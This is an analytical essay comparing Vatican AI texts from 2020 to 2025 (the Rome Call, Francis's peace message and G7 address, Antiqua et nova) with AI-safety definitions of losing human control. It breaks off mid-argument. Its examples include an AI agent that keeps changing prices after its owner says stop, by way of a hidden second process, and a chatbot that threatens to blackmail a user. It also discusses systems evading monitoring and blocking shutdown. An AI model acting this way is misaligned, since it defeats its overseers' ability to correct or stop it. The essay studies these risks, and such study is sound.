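# How Vatican documents on AI from 2020 to 2025 treat autonomous AI and loss of human control

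## The documents and what "loss of control" means

Between 2020 and 2025, the Vatican issued or backed a series of texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Popes Francis and Leo XIV and their departments wrote about work, war, schooling, medicine and the difference between a person and a machine. They mostly describe AI as an instrument whose good or harm comes from the people who design and use it (the "tool view"). In a few places they also concede that a system may act in ways its makers and users do not control.

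The idea that AI is only an instrument does not obviously fit with the idea that a system can escape human direction. The first implies that the remedy for harm is better people and better rules, but if a system can escape direction, good people with good rules may still fail to prevent harm. It therefore matters how much attention the popes and their departments give to the second idea, and with what authority they address it.

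### The texts and their authority

In order of date, the main texts are these:

- The *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, of 28 February 2020. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, sponsored it and signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. It runs to a few pages and invites other companies, governments and institutions to sign.
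- A message for the World Day of Peace, which the Church keeps each 1 January. Pope Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, wrote to Catholics, heads of state and government, leaders of other religions and civil society. The message has eight sections and bears the date 8 December 2023; the Vatican's *World Day of Peace 2024*, a notice of its publication, gives 14 December as the day of release.
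- Francis's address of 14 June 2024 to the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at their session on AI in southern Italy. This is a single speech to political leaders.
- The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), Latin for "ancient and new", a note of 117 paragraphs dated 28 January 2025. It comes from two dicasteries (departments of the Roman Curia, the Vatican's central administration), one for the Doctrine of the Faith and one for Culture and Education. They wrote it especially for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also for a wider public.
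- The first statements of Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025. These are short speeches and messages, to audiences that range from the cardinals to conferences on technology.
- *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo's first encyclical, a formal papal letter on a matter of teaching. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the official notice, he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. It came out on 25 May, with five chapters and 245 points, as the news agency LaPresse (2026) reported. It falls outside the period and serves here as the sequel.

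These texts do not bind Catholics equally, because they carry different degrees of magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. The Rome Call carries none. It is a pledge whose force comes from its signatories, including companies and governments that have no power to make Church doctrine. Papal messages and addresses are ordinary papal teaching, which Catholics should take seriously but which the pope does not present as definitive. The two dicasteries wrote *Antiqua et nova*. Francis approved it at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, which gives it standing, though it is not his own letter.

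An encyclical ranks above all of these documents. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) says in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary with the same title as the encyclical, that the main change since 2025 is in scope and authority. He contrasts the 2025 note, issued by two Vatican departments, with a papal letter that carries the full weight of Catholic social teaching. He expects readers to look back on the note as the groundwork for the encyclical.

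Ranking the documents by authority helps only a little when two of them differ. In the peace message, Francis expected human beings to go on determining or enabling the purpose of what machines do. Thirteen months later, the dicasteries wrote in *Antiqua et nova* that people's ability to keep control over AI models may diminish as the models learn more independently. It is hard to say which text should prevail, because the pope wrote the peace message himself but for an occasion, while his departments wrote *Antiqua et nova* as doctrine and he approved it. Perhaps neither has to prevail, since Francis was writing about purposes and the dicasteries about control. A clear statement in an encyclical would outrank both.

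A document's type is only one sign of its weight. The Second Vatican Council, in its constitution on the Church, *Lumen gentium* (1964), told Catholics to consider also how often a pope repeats a teaching and how he words it. These signs matter particularly for *Antiqua et nova*, which the ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a May 2025 commentary of the same title, describes as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican authorities had already stated. Many of the note's paragraphs quote Francis, and those lines had his authority before the dicasteries used them. The paragraph on weakening control contains no quotation or footnote, so the dicasteries apparently wrote it in their own words.

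A document's rank helps establish only what the Church teaches. Whether people will keep control of advanced AI is partly an engineering question, and the reliability of a pope's judgment on the engineering depends on the evidence behind it.

### Three meanings of "losing control"

People use the phrase for at least three situations, and all three come up in the Vatican texts.

In a delegated decision, people hand a judgment to a machine, by choice or by habit, while keeping the power to take it back. For example, a bank that lets a scoring program decide who gets a mortgage could quickly return those decisions to its loan officers. Pope Francis used the mortgage case in the peace message, along with job applications, forecasts of whether a convict will reoffend, and asylum claims. He worried that such systems remove the layers of human mediation, so that one systematic error multiplies across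 many cases. The applicant may never meet anyone who can hear her out.

Loss of control over an AI system is a different problem, in which the people responsible for the system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Suppose a shopkeeper puts an AI agent in charge of her online store. The agent is autonomous in the modest sense that it chooses steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, which does not imply free will or consciousness. She tells it to stop changing the prices, but they keep changing because the agent earlier set up a second process that she does not know about. She wants to take back the decision and cannot. This is a small case, and closing the account would probably end it.

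The remaining meaning is control of people through AI, in which a few companies or states use it to steer or dominate many others. A video app that ranks clips to keep a teenager watching, or to influence her parents' votes, may do exactly what its owner wants while the family loses some control over its own attention and opinions, possibly without noticing. In the peace message, Francis warned of algorithms that use people's data to control their mental and relational habits for commercial or political ends. The dicasteries added a concern about the few companies that hold power over mainstream AI.

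The three cases differ in who can still stop the system. The bank can switch off its scoring program, and the app's owner can change the ranking, but the shopkeeper's orders have no effect. So remedies that suit the first two cases, such as keeping a person in the bank's decision or regulating the app's owner, may do nothing for her.

### How AI researchers define it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence by experts, published in February 2026, covers a more serious loss of control than the shopkeeper's case. In the scenarios it covers, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

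The first half of this definition excludes misuse. If a thief steals a system and uses it to do harm, the system is still under someone's control. The second half excludes failures that people can correct. The report gives the example of an early chatbot that produced threats to blackmail and ruin a user, which nobody intended. The chatbot was misaligned, because its behaviour conflicted with what its makers and users wanted, but it had not escaped human control.

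A severe loss-of-control scenario would require three conditions at once. The system must be capable of undermining control, for instance by evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and blocking attempts to shut it down. It must have a propensity to use those capabilities, either because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned. And people must have deployed it where it can do damage, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can reach and what actions it is permitted to take. These capabilities concern only outputs and their effects, and the definition does not require the system to be conscious or have experiences. A reader can therefore accept everything the Vatican teaches about the human mind and still ask whether the three conditions might be met.

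Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, the report concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. Such assessments date quickly, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, already lists new research on behaviour that undermines control and on highly autonomous agents in cyber operations. It cites cases of current systems using limited forms of these capabilities in certain scenarios, but distinguishes evidence about single capabilities from evidence that a system could bring about full loss of control.

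Researchers also differ on what counts as loss of control. The February report covers *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the controls on them. It distinguishes this from *passive* loss, in which people rely on AI so widely for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control, and it discusses part of that subject under risks to human autonomy. The Singapore document includes both kinds in a single definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. It also makes the fair criticism that much writing on the subject never explains what being in control consists of.

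How much the Vatican has written about loss of control depends largely on the definition. Only a handful of passages concern loss of control in the narrow, active sense. A definition that includes passive loss also covers the many warnings about delegated decisions, and makes the Vatican seem far more alert to the danger. Treating the two separately keeps the assessment from depending on which definition is chosen.

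They are connected, though. A bank that dismissed its loan officers years ago may have nobody left who can judge a loan or tell when the program has gone wrong. Some researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue more generally that people in critical sectors may become less able to oversee AI as their decision-making skills degrade. The report describes the wider effects on society as highly speculative for now, and there are few long-term studies.

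The narrow definition comes from AI safety, while much of the Vatican's subject matter belongs to AI ethics. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, finds that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. AI safety concentrates on what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and therefore on existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. AI ethics concentrates on harms from present technology, such as bias, deepfakes, loss of privacy, disputes over intellectual property and energy use. Häggström rejects the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

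The safety and ethics camps disagree about whose concerns should get more attention. Häggström, who places himself on the safety side, reads the literature as showing that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He also cites two early studies, neither of which he considers conclusive, on whether discussion of safety crowds out ethics. In one, AI ethics seems to have gained attention and resources during 2023, when existential risk was in the news. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about safety concerns became more willing to support work on ethical problems.

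*Antiqua et nova* is mostly about AI ethics. Its chapter on specific questions has ten headings, including work, healthcare, education, misinformation, privacy and the environment. The term "existential risk" appears in one paragraph, under the heading on warfare.

### Catholic ideas behind the texts

The popes and dicasteries base their account of AI on their understanding of the human person, and three parts of that understanding come up repeatedly.

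One is moral agency, which these documents attribute only to persons. The Vatican's note describes a moral agent as someone who exercises freedom in decisions and accepts their consequences, so when an AI system does harm, responsibility must be traced to a human being. The dicasteries admit that this can be hard, because very deep neural networks (programs that learn patterns from data through many layers of calculation) are difficult to understand. Although the note does not regard machines as moral agents, it describes AI as designed to learn and make certain choices autonomously, including solutions its programmers did not foresee.

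The second idea is that the intellect is more than calculation. The dicasteries take it from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who held that human intelligence works in two modes. *Ratio*, or reason, moves step by step through an argument to a judgment. *Intellectus*, or intellect, grasps a truth directly, and argument depends on it because reasoning has to start from something already seen to be true. Computation at most imitates *ratio*. Human understanding also grows out of a body, relationships and a life history, none of which a program has. The dicasteries therefore call AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

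This is a claim about what kind of thing AI is, so better performance would not refute it. In a footnote, the dicasteries consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and conclude that even a system that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". Filipović, who is broadly sympathetic to the note, thinks it separates person and machine too sharply. He objects that people always rely on technologies and other tools of knowledge to approach the true and the good, so they cannot compare humans and machines from a standpoint free of technology.

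The last idea is the technocratic paradigm, Pope Francis's name for the habit of treating every problem as technical and efficiency as the highest measure. He developed it in his environmental encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), before he wrote at length about AI. The dicasteries apply it to hospitals that would ration treatment mainly by cost or efficiency, and to an economy that comes to see human labour as an expense to cut. In the peace message, Pope Francis linked this paradigm to control, warning that people who try to overcome every limit through technology, out of an "obsessive desire to control everything", risk losing control over themselves.

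If the technocratic paradigm is the problem, the danger begins with people, before any machine misbehaves. When efficiency is the highest measure and a program decides faster and more cheaply than a loan officer, nobody has a reason to keep the loan officer. This diagnosis explains well why people delegate so much and why those who own the systems gain power over those who do not, but it explains much less about a system that keeps acting after its owners no longer want it to.

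## AI as a tool shaped by its makers: the Rome Call of 2020

The Rome Call also starts from people rather than machines, and of all the Vatican-backed texts, it treats AI most purely as a tool. It aims to prevent harm by persuading AI's makers before they build anything.

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) describes AI as a tool in two sentences, one about building and keeping international peace, the other about the good of humanity and the planet. In both, AI becomes a good tool only if people meet a condition. The first requires robust digital security, and the second requires a public debate centred on human rights.

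### Who signed, and what they took on

Five people signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020, at the end of a congress in Rome. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* lists Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Academy; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Dongyu Qu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister of innovation. David Sassoli, president of the European Parliament, gave a speech but is not on the list.

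Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021, and it has gathered signatures for the Rome Call since. According to the foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), eight universities signed in October 2022, and Jewish and Muslim leaders signed with Paglia at the Vatican in January 2023. Cisco signed in April 2024 (Holy See Press Office, 2024). In July 2024, a meeting in Hiroshima brought sixteen new signatories and representatives of eleven world religions, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The chipmaker Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce that October.

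The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier technology signatories. The list may be incomplete, but it includes none of the firms best known for training the most advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In remarks published among the RenAIssance Foundation's *Speeches*, Paglia told the first signatories to expect real costs and said that endorsing the Call entails a commitment in how companies develop and distribute their products. However, the Call itself has no audit, deadline or penalty.

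### What the Call asks of a developer

Ethics is one of the Call's three areas, and a developer could turn most of its requirements into a checklist. The signatories hold that AI must serve every human being and the natural environment, that algorithms must not discriminate, that nobody may use AI to exploit people, especially the vulnerable, and that people must know when they are dealing with a machine.

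The *Education* section of the Rome Call mainly sets tasks for schools and governments. It asks them to keep offline services open to the elderly, use AI to include people with disabilities, and write curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology. The section also concerns developers, because the signatories want the social and ethical impact of AI at the core of any teaching about it.

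The demands under *rights* are the most concrete. The signatories want regulation for technologies that carry a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. They also propose a "duty of explanation", so that people can learn the logic behind an algorithm's decisions. This part ends with six principles, each a line or two long, and leaves their application to the companies. For the developer of the bank's mortgage program, they might come to this:

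- **Transparency.** AI systems must in principle be explainable. The developer has to be able to tell a rejected applicant why the program turned her down.
- **Inclusion.** Everyone's needs count, so that everyone can benefit. The program should not fail people with seasonal jobs or no credit history because its designers never thought of them.
- **Responsibility.** Those who design and deploy AI must proceed responsibly and openly. The short version on the foundation's website, the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, is stricter: someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The developer and the bank would need to settle in advance who answers for a wrongful refusal.
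- **Impartiality.** Nobody should create bias or act on it. The developer can compare refusal rates among similar applicants from different groups.
- **Reliability.** The system must be able to work reliably, next year as well as on the day of the demonstration.
- **Security and privacy.** The system must work securely and respect users' privacy, which here means keeping the applicants' files from thieves and inquisitive staff.

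### The case for starting with the makers

The signatories call their approach "algor-ethics", meaning ethics by design from the beginning of each algorithm's development. Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, argued at the signing that this early start is needed because if ethics is considered only when the product is "built and in the box", people can only try to regulate its use. By then, he said, experience shows that appealing to principles is "almost useless". He wanted ethics to begin with the choice of which projects to fund.

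This seems right about many ordinary products. If a bank discovers after two years that the data in its mortgage program is skewed, it has already refused people mortgages and retrained its staff around the program. The applicants had no influence over the data. The developers had the most power to prevent the harm, while the program was still easy to change.

The tool view also holds people responsible for what an AI program does. Somebody chose the data, and somebody at the bank chose to rely on the result, so the bank cannot excuse itself by blaming the vendor, nor the vendor by blaming the data. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor at the Academy, still held this view in May 2026. In a speech reported in the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026), he said that AI cannot decide on its own what is right or what deserves protection,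 and that "this responsibility remains ours". He thought that the years since 2020 had strongly confirmed the Call.

Another attraction is that companies can act on the duties. In 2020 an engineer could already measure refusal rates, but it was much less clear what she should do about a future system that might resist her. People who disagree about minds and machines can also sign the same document. Brad Smith called the principles "a real framework for the future" in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020). The same article noted that countries, companies and universities had all issued their own lists, and that ethicists found the discussion fragmented. A short text that both a software company and a rabbi can accept has some value when the discussion is so divided.

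Some in the Vatican doubt that companies would follow a code like the Rome Call. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who heads the Pontifical Academy of Theology, said in May 2026 that profit-driven technology giants would manipulate and bypass a code of ethics as they pleased, as Angelus News reported in *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*. He was speaking of ethical codes in general, and he may well be right about the companies. But his objection concerns compliance and would apply equally to a code that required every system to have an off switch. It does not address whether the Rome Call would keep AI under control if companies followed it faithfully.

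### What it contains on autonomy and control

The Call does not contain the words "autonomy", "control", "oversight" or "shutdown". It has no provision for a system that behaves in ways its makers did not expect, or for a person who needs to intervene while a system is running.

A few phrases in the Rome Call come close to addressing autonomous AI and loss of human control. The signatories want technology to support people rather than gradually replace them, and they describe machines that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human". They ask whether new forms of automation call for stronger responsibilities, but don't answer. They also want to protect areas of freedom that "algorithmic conditioning" could threaten.

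The signatories of the Rome Call include a duty of explanation. They want people to understand the decision-making criteria of "AI-based algorithmic agents" and "their purpose and objectives". A developer who could accurately report what a system actually pursues would be much closer to detecting misalignment. However, the signatories assume that the developer already knows the objectives and owes the public an account of them. They do not consider that a developer might report the intended objective in good faith and be wrong about what the system pursues.

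Of the three meanings of losing control, the Call covers the control of people through AI fairly well, warning about exploitation and about influence on mental and interpersonal habits. It partly covers delegated decisions. Applicants should get an explanation and should not suffer discrimination, but the Call gives them no right to have a person decide their case. It does not cover loss of control over a system. If the shopkeeper's agent keeps changing prices after she has told it to stop, the Call would entitle her to an account of its purpose and the name of someone responsible, but not to a way of stopping it.

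Even on a generous reading, the Rome Call's principles of reliability and security describe how a system ought to behave but create no duty to prepare for one that behaves otherwise. The wording allows a reading that covers loss of control, since one could argue that an agent that ignores its owner is not working reliably and that an agent that sets up hidden processes is not working securely. But reliability usually means that a system does the same thing dependably, and a system can dependably pursue the wrong goal. Security, which the Call pairs with privacy, most naturally concerns intruders and leaked data.

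Other institutions had already written down such a duty. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published ten months before the Call, the European Commission also described AI as a tool that has to serve people, but warned that AI enables machines to learn and to carry out decisions without human intervention. The Commission's first requirement was human agency and oversight. It also asked for a fall-back plan in case of problems and, where possible, for ways to reverse unintended consequences. It added that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance that system needs.

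Viewing AI as a tool did not oblige the Academy to leave these things out. People regard cars as tools and still want brakes on them. The Academy may have wanted a text short enough for everyone to sign, but a seventh principle on human oversight would have added little length.

### What Pope Francis added on the same day

That day, Paglia read out an address Pope Francis had prepared for the Academy's assembly. In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy*, Francis (2020) supported the Call but complicated the view of AI as an instrument in human hands.

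He observed that important decisions in medicine, the economy and society now result from both human will and a series of algorithmic inputs. A personal act has become a meeting point between something truly human and "an automatic calculus". This makes it increasingly hard to understand the object of the act (in Catholic moral theology, what the person is choosing to do), foresee its effects, and say what each factor contributed.

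Suppose a doctor sends a patient home after a program rates his chest pain as low risk. She was already inclined to send him home, but the rating may have made her more confident. If he has a heart attack that night, she may not know how much of the decision was hers.

This is the closest the texts of that day come to admitting unpredictability. Francis is describing decisions that people have partly delegated to machines, and he never suggests that a machine might act independently of people. Even so, the Call's promise that someone will always take responsibility is harder to keep if nobody can separate the human contribution from the automatic one, as when a hospital can name a responsible doctor but cannot tell how much she decided.

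Francis also denied that these tools are neutral, since they shape the world and engage people's consciences. He thought it was not enough to train people to use them correctly or to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers. He wanted intermediate social bodies that could express the ethical sensibilities of users and educators. His view of AI as a tool goes further than the familiar one, in which only the user matters, because it includes the maker's choices, which affect what the product does whatever the user intends.

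His account of algor-ethics is also broader than the Call's. He described it as a new discipline, "the ethical development of algorithms", that could bring the Church's social principles of dignity, justice, subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the smallest competent group) and solidarity into digital technology. Its aim would be a competent and shared review of how people and technology interact. Paglia likewise spoke at the signing of "skilled and shared oversight" of the processes that govern this interaction. Such a review could in principle continue after release and catch a system that had begun to misbehave. But neither man specified this, and the text the companies signed does not include oversight.

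### The Hiroshima addendum

Before religious leaders met in Hiroshima in July 2024, the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) announced that Father Paolo Benanti, a professor of the ethics of technology, would present an addendum on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) there. The addendum was to become an integral part of the Rome Call.

The *Hiroshima Addendum*, as published by Religions for Peace Japan, applies the six principles to this newer technology. Transparency now means that people can immediately recognise machine-made content. Accountability now means certifying where a picture or recording came from, because of misinformation about the pandemic and elections. Inclusion extends to the world's cultures and languages. The addendum calls for special attention to "robustness" under reliability and mentions the "great power" of these systems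 under security. It does not address autonomy, human control or the means to stop a system.

Human control did come up at the meeting. In *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, a message that Paglia read aloud, Francis (2024) repeated the request he had made to the G7 a month earlier for "proper human control" over the choices of AI programs. He had also praised the Rome Call at the G7. A separate declaration, the *Hiroshima Appeal*, also published by Religions for Peace Japan, condemned weapons that attack without human judgment and warned that states might leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. The addendum was apparently written with fake images and elections in mind, and it left the question of control to the other texts.

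Governments were moving faster. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, revised its AI principles in 2024. Its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. The Rome Call's line on reliability can be read as implying roughly the same requirement, but only with effort.

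### The assumption about design

The Call's approach assumes that a well-designed system stays as designed, though its signatories never defend this assumption. It is mostly reasonable for the mortgage program, whose developers train it once, test it, and can compare its results with last year's. It is weaker for a system that keeps learning, or that acts for long periods in situations nobody tested. It also fails if training has produced a system different from the one the developers believe they made, and researchers have since gathered evidence that this can happen.

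A company can accept full responsibility for an AI agent and pay for the damage it causes even if it cannot stop the agent. When Salesforce's president, Sabastian Niles, signed the Rome Call in October 2025, he mentioned Agentforce, the company's product for building AI agents, and said it was critical that "humans and AI agents work together responsibly". None of the Rome Call's six principles, by then more than five years old, mentions stopping an agent.

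That same month a group of Christian and Jewish leaders, meeting in Rome independently of the Vatican, took three of their requirements from the Rome Call and added that AI must stay under human control. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes their reasoning: "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." They opposed building superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. They still see AI as a tool and hold people responsible, but they think developers could fail to keep it a tool.

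## AI as a tool that makes choices: Pope Francis in 2024

Pope Francis relied less on good design than the Rome Call's signatories did. His message at the start of 2024 still attributed nearly every danger of AI to people, but in June he told the G7 that AI is a tool that can make choices of its own, and that neither its users nor its programmers will fully control whether it is used well.

### The message for the World Day of Peace

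When the Vatican launched the message in December 2023, a speaker called its subject "perhaps the highest-stake gamble of our future", in remarks published by the Holy See Press Office. Most of the message is about what people build, for whose benefit and at whose expense, rather than about dangerous machines.

In 2024, Pope Francis went a step beyond the Rome Call. As in his 2020 address, he thought trusting designers was not enough, and he wanted bodies that would examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected. He also called AI devices "socio-technical systems", whose impact depends on their technical design, the aims of their owners and developers, and the situations in which people use them. For example, a program that sorts patients well in a quiet city hospital may sort them badly in a tent after an earthquake, even if nobody has changed it or means any harm. Good design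 and good intentions may therefore not be enough, even when a machine does what it was programmed to do.

Five passages in the message come close to the subject of control, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Francis wrote that science and technology now give people unprecedented control over reality and many options, including some that may put our survival at risk. He was writing about technology in general and had not yet turned to AI. The danger he describes comes from people having too much control over the world and using it badly. This is misuse on the largest scale, and it doesn't fit any of the three meanings of losing control.

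The third section of the message, headed "machines that 'learn' by themselves", discusses disinformation campaigns, privacy, intellectual property, and programs that produce plausible but unfounded statements. Francis listed discrimination, interference in elections and a surveillance society as results of misuse. Surveillance is a way of controlling people through AI. The section does not describe loss of control over a system, although it would have been the natural place to ask whether a machine that learns might end up doing something its makers did not want.

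In a passage about delegated decisions, Francis expected people to go on determining or enabling the purpose of what machines do. This sounds reassuring, but in the next sentence he worries that the criteria behind some decisions may become less clear, that responsibility may be concealed, and that producers may evade their duty to the community. If purposes come from people, then people must answer for the results, and the danger is that they will use the machine to avoid doing so.

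However, "enabled" is looser than "determined". A man who leaves his gate open enables his dog to roam the village without choosing that it should. On that reading, the sentence could still be true of a system that does things nobody asked for, but it would offer little comfort. Francis also observed that as algorithms become faster and more complex, it becomes harder to understand why they produced a particular result. Although he did not draw this conclusion, if the bank cannot tell why its program refused a mortgage, it also cannot be sure that the program was serving the bank's purpose.

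**Control over ourselves.** Francis used the words "losing control" in only one passage, a warning to people who want technology to remove every limit. He meant self-mastery, which people could lose even if their machines worked perfectly. He went on to warn of a "technological dictatorship" and of knowledge and wealth accumulating in a few hands, which both concern control of people through AI. The warning about limits may also apply indirectly to runaway systems, since a company that rejects limits is unlikely to switch off a profitable product in time, but Francis did not make that connection himself.

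Francis asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems, arguing that such a system can never be a morally responsible subject. His concern is again with delegating a decision, and his moral objection would hold even if the weapons never malfunctioned. He also feared that sophisticated weapons might fall into the wrong hands, and later in the message he asked states for a binding treaty on AI.

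Francis did not write in any of the five passages that an AI system might act against the wishes of the people in charge of it. He came much closer to saying so in June.

### From the flint knife to the independent choice

*Pope to G7* (Tulloch, 2024), from the Vatican's news service, reported that Francis was the first pope to address the G7. The English text of his address is titled "An exciting and fearsome tool" (Holy See Press Office, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, 2024), and its argument about control takes up only about a page.

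Francis began by saying that AI is "above all else a tool", whose benefits or harm will depend on its use. This is surely so, he added, because it has been true of every tool since the dawn of time. The strength of this argument from past experience depends on whether AI resembles earlier tools, and Francis soon cast some doubt on that resemblance.

Francis's example of an ordinary tool was the flint knife, which our ancestors used both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other. He said the same of nuclear fusion, which could provide clean energy or reduce the planet to ashes. Fusion is far more destructive than a knife, yet he put the two together because the outcome in both cases depends on how people use them. The amount of damage AI might do therefore cannot be what makes it different.

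Francis then called AI "a still more complex tool" and said he would "almost say" that it is a tool *sui generis*, meaning of its own kind. A knife is under the control of the person holding it, and its good use depends only on that person. AI, by contrast, can adapt autonomously to its task and, if designed to, can make choices independent of the person to reach the intended goal.

Two phrases limit this claim. "If designed this way" means that developers choose whether to make a system independent, and they remain answerable if they do. "Intended goal", which in Italian is *prefissato* ("fixed in advance"), means that the machine chooses only how to reach a goal people have set. The shopkeeper who tells her agent to increase profits has not approved each new price, but she chose the goal those prices serve.

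Francis accurately described this modest sense of autonomy, without suggesting that the machine has a will. But he assumed that the system pursues the goal somebody fixed. His description does not allow for a case in which training has left the system pursuing a slightly different goal, so that its independent choices will carry it further and further from what its owner wanted.

A footnote to the sentence on independent choices refers to the third section of the peace message, on machines that "learn", but that section does not contain the claim. Francis seems to have added it between December and June, though he (or whoever prepared the notes) presented it as settled.

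### Choices and decisions

Francis accepted that machines can choose but denied that they can decide. A machine makes a technical choice when it selects one of several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. Human beings choose too, but "in their hearts" they are also capable of deciding, which calls for a practical evaluation. Francis connected deciding with wisdom, particularly *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for good judgment about how to act in a particular situation. He gave the example of governing, where one person's decision has consequences for many others.

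The official English translation slightly blurs the distinction between a choice and a decision. It calls a decision "a more strategic element of a choice", which makes deciding sound like a part of choosing. In the Italian text, *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo*, Pope Francis (2024) more probably called a decision something more strategic *than* a choice. This reading makes better sense, because a machine can then complete a choice without deciding anything.

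The mortgage program shows the difference between a choice and a decision. It makes a choice when it compares an applicant's record with many thousands of others and places her below the cutoff. A loan officer might learn that she missed her payments while nursing her mother and has since gone back to work. He has to weigh what the bank owes her against what it owes its depositors, so even a refusal would be his decision.

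Francis's argument for leaving important decisions to people is strong because, unlike an argument based on machine error, it would still hold if machines made fewer mistakes than people do. He saw only "a future without hope" for people who can no longer decide about themselves and their own lives. Someone who lets a program pick her job, her town and her husband has given up something important even if the program picks well. *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary on the Italian news site Il Sussidiario, is otherwise critical of the speech but singles out the passage on deciding as deserving great attention, regretting only that Francis never spoke of conscience.

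The distinction is less useful for judging danger, because it sorts acts by who performs them, regardless of their consequences. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent makes a thousand small technical choices about suppliers, prices and discounts. By the time she considers what kind of shop she wants to run, the agent's contracts have left her little to decide, even though nobody took the decision from her.

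A machine's choice can also do terrible harm without any decision behind it. Francis knew this, because he went straight on to lethal autonomous weapons, which he wanted states to ban. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said, using the verb he had just reserved for what machines can do. A technical selection among possibilities is enough to kill someone, so the claim that machines do not decide is no reason to think them safe, and Francis did not use it as one.

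Francis was less consistent about whether machines choose independently. In one paragraph he says AI can make choices independent of the person, and in the next he says machines "seem to know how to choose independently". The most charitable reading is that he used the word in two senses. On that reading, machines are independent in the practical sense that they act without a person's approval, but they only seem independent in the sense of acting freely.

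Between the passages on decisions and weapons, Francis made his main request, that people safeguard "a space for proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs", because human dignity depends on it. The Italian text sets a stricter standard in two ways. It describes the control as *significativo*, "meaningful", the word used in the English peace message for the oversight of weapons. It also extends the control to the program's *process* of choosing. A bank that reviews a sample of refusals each month has some control over the program's choices, but to control the process it would also have to know which data and criteria the program uses and be able to change them.

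The request fits decisions delegated to AI well. It assumes that the space for human control still exists and that people will keep it if they are careful. Francis then wrote a sentence that makes this less certain.

### The sentence on users and programmers

Directly after the ban on killing by machines in the written address, Francis wrote that the good use of AI, "at least of advanced forms", will not be "fully under the control" of either the users or the programmers who set a system's original purposes at the design stage.

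The grammatical subject of this sentence is good use (*il buon uso* in the Italian). Francis wrote that good use will not be fully under control, not that advanced AI will be out of control, though readers could easily take the sentence for a warning that machines will escape. His claim covers advanced systems and perhaps no others. He denied only full control, so some control remains. He was also making a prediction, which leaves open how things stood in 2024.

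The choice of subject makes sense given Francis's comparison with a knife. He had just said that the good use of a knife depends only on the person who uses it, whereas he says the good use of advanced AI does not depend only on its users, or even on its users and programmers together.

Francis had started from the premise that the benefits or harm of AI depend on its use. If users and programmers do not fully control whether AI is used well, then they do not fully control the balance of benefit and harm either, though he did not spell this out. The tool view attributes that balance to these same two groups, the people who use and design AI. Francis did not release them from responsibility, since people can be responsible for harm without being at fault. But he gave up the idea that harm can come only from somebody's bad intentions or poor work.

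He was brief about what else good use depends on. The surrounding text supports at least three answers.

One account is political. Pope Francis's 2024 address ends by saying that it is up to everyone to make good use of AI, but that politics must create the conditions for it. A programmer at the video app might want a gentler ranking, and so might the teenager, but the company's owners keep the ranking as it is and no law requires them to change it. On this account, the sentence is about power, and the remedy is legislation.

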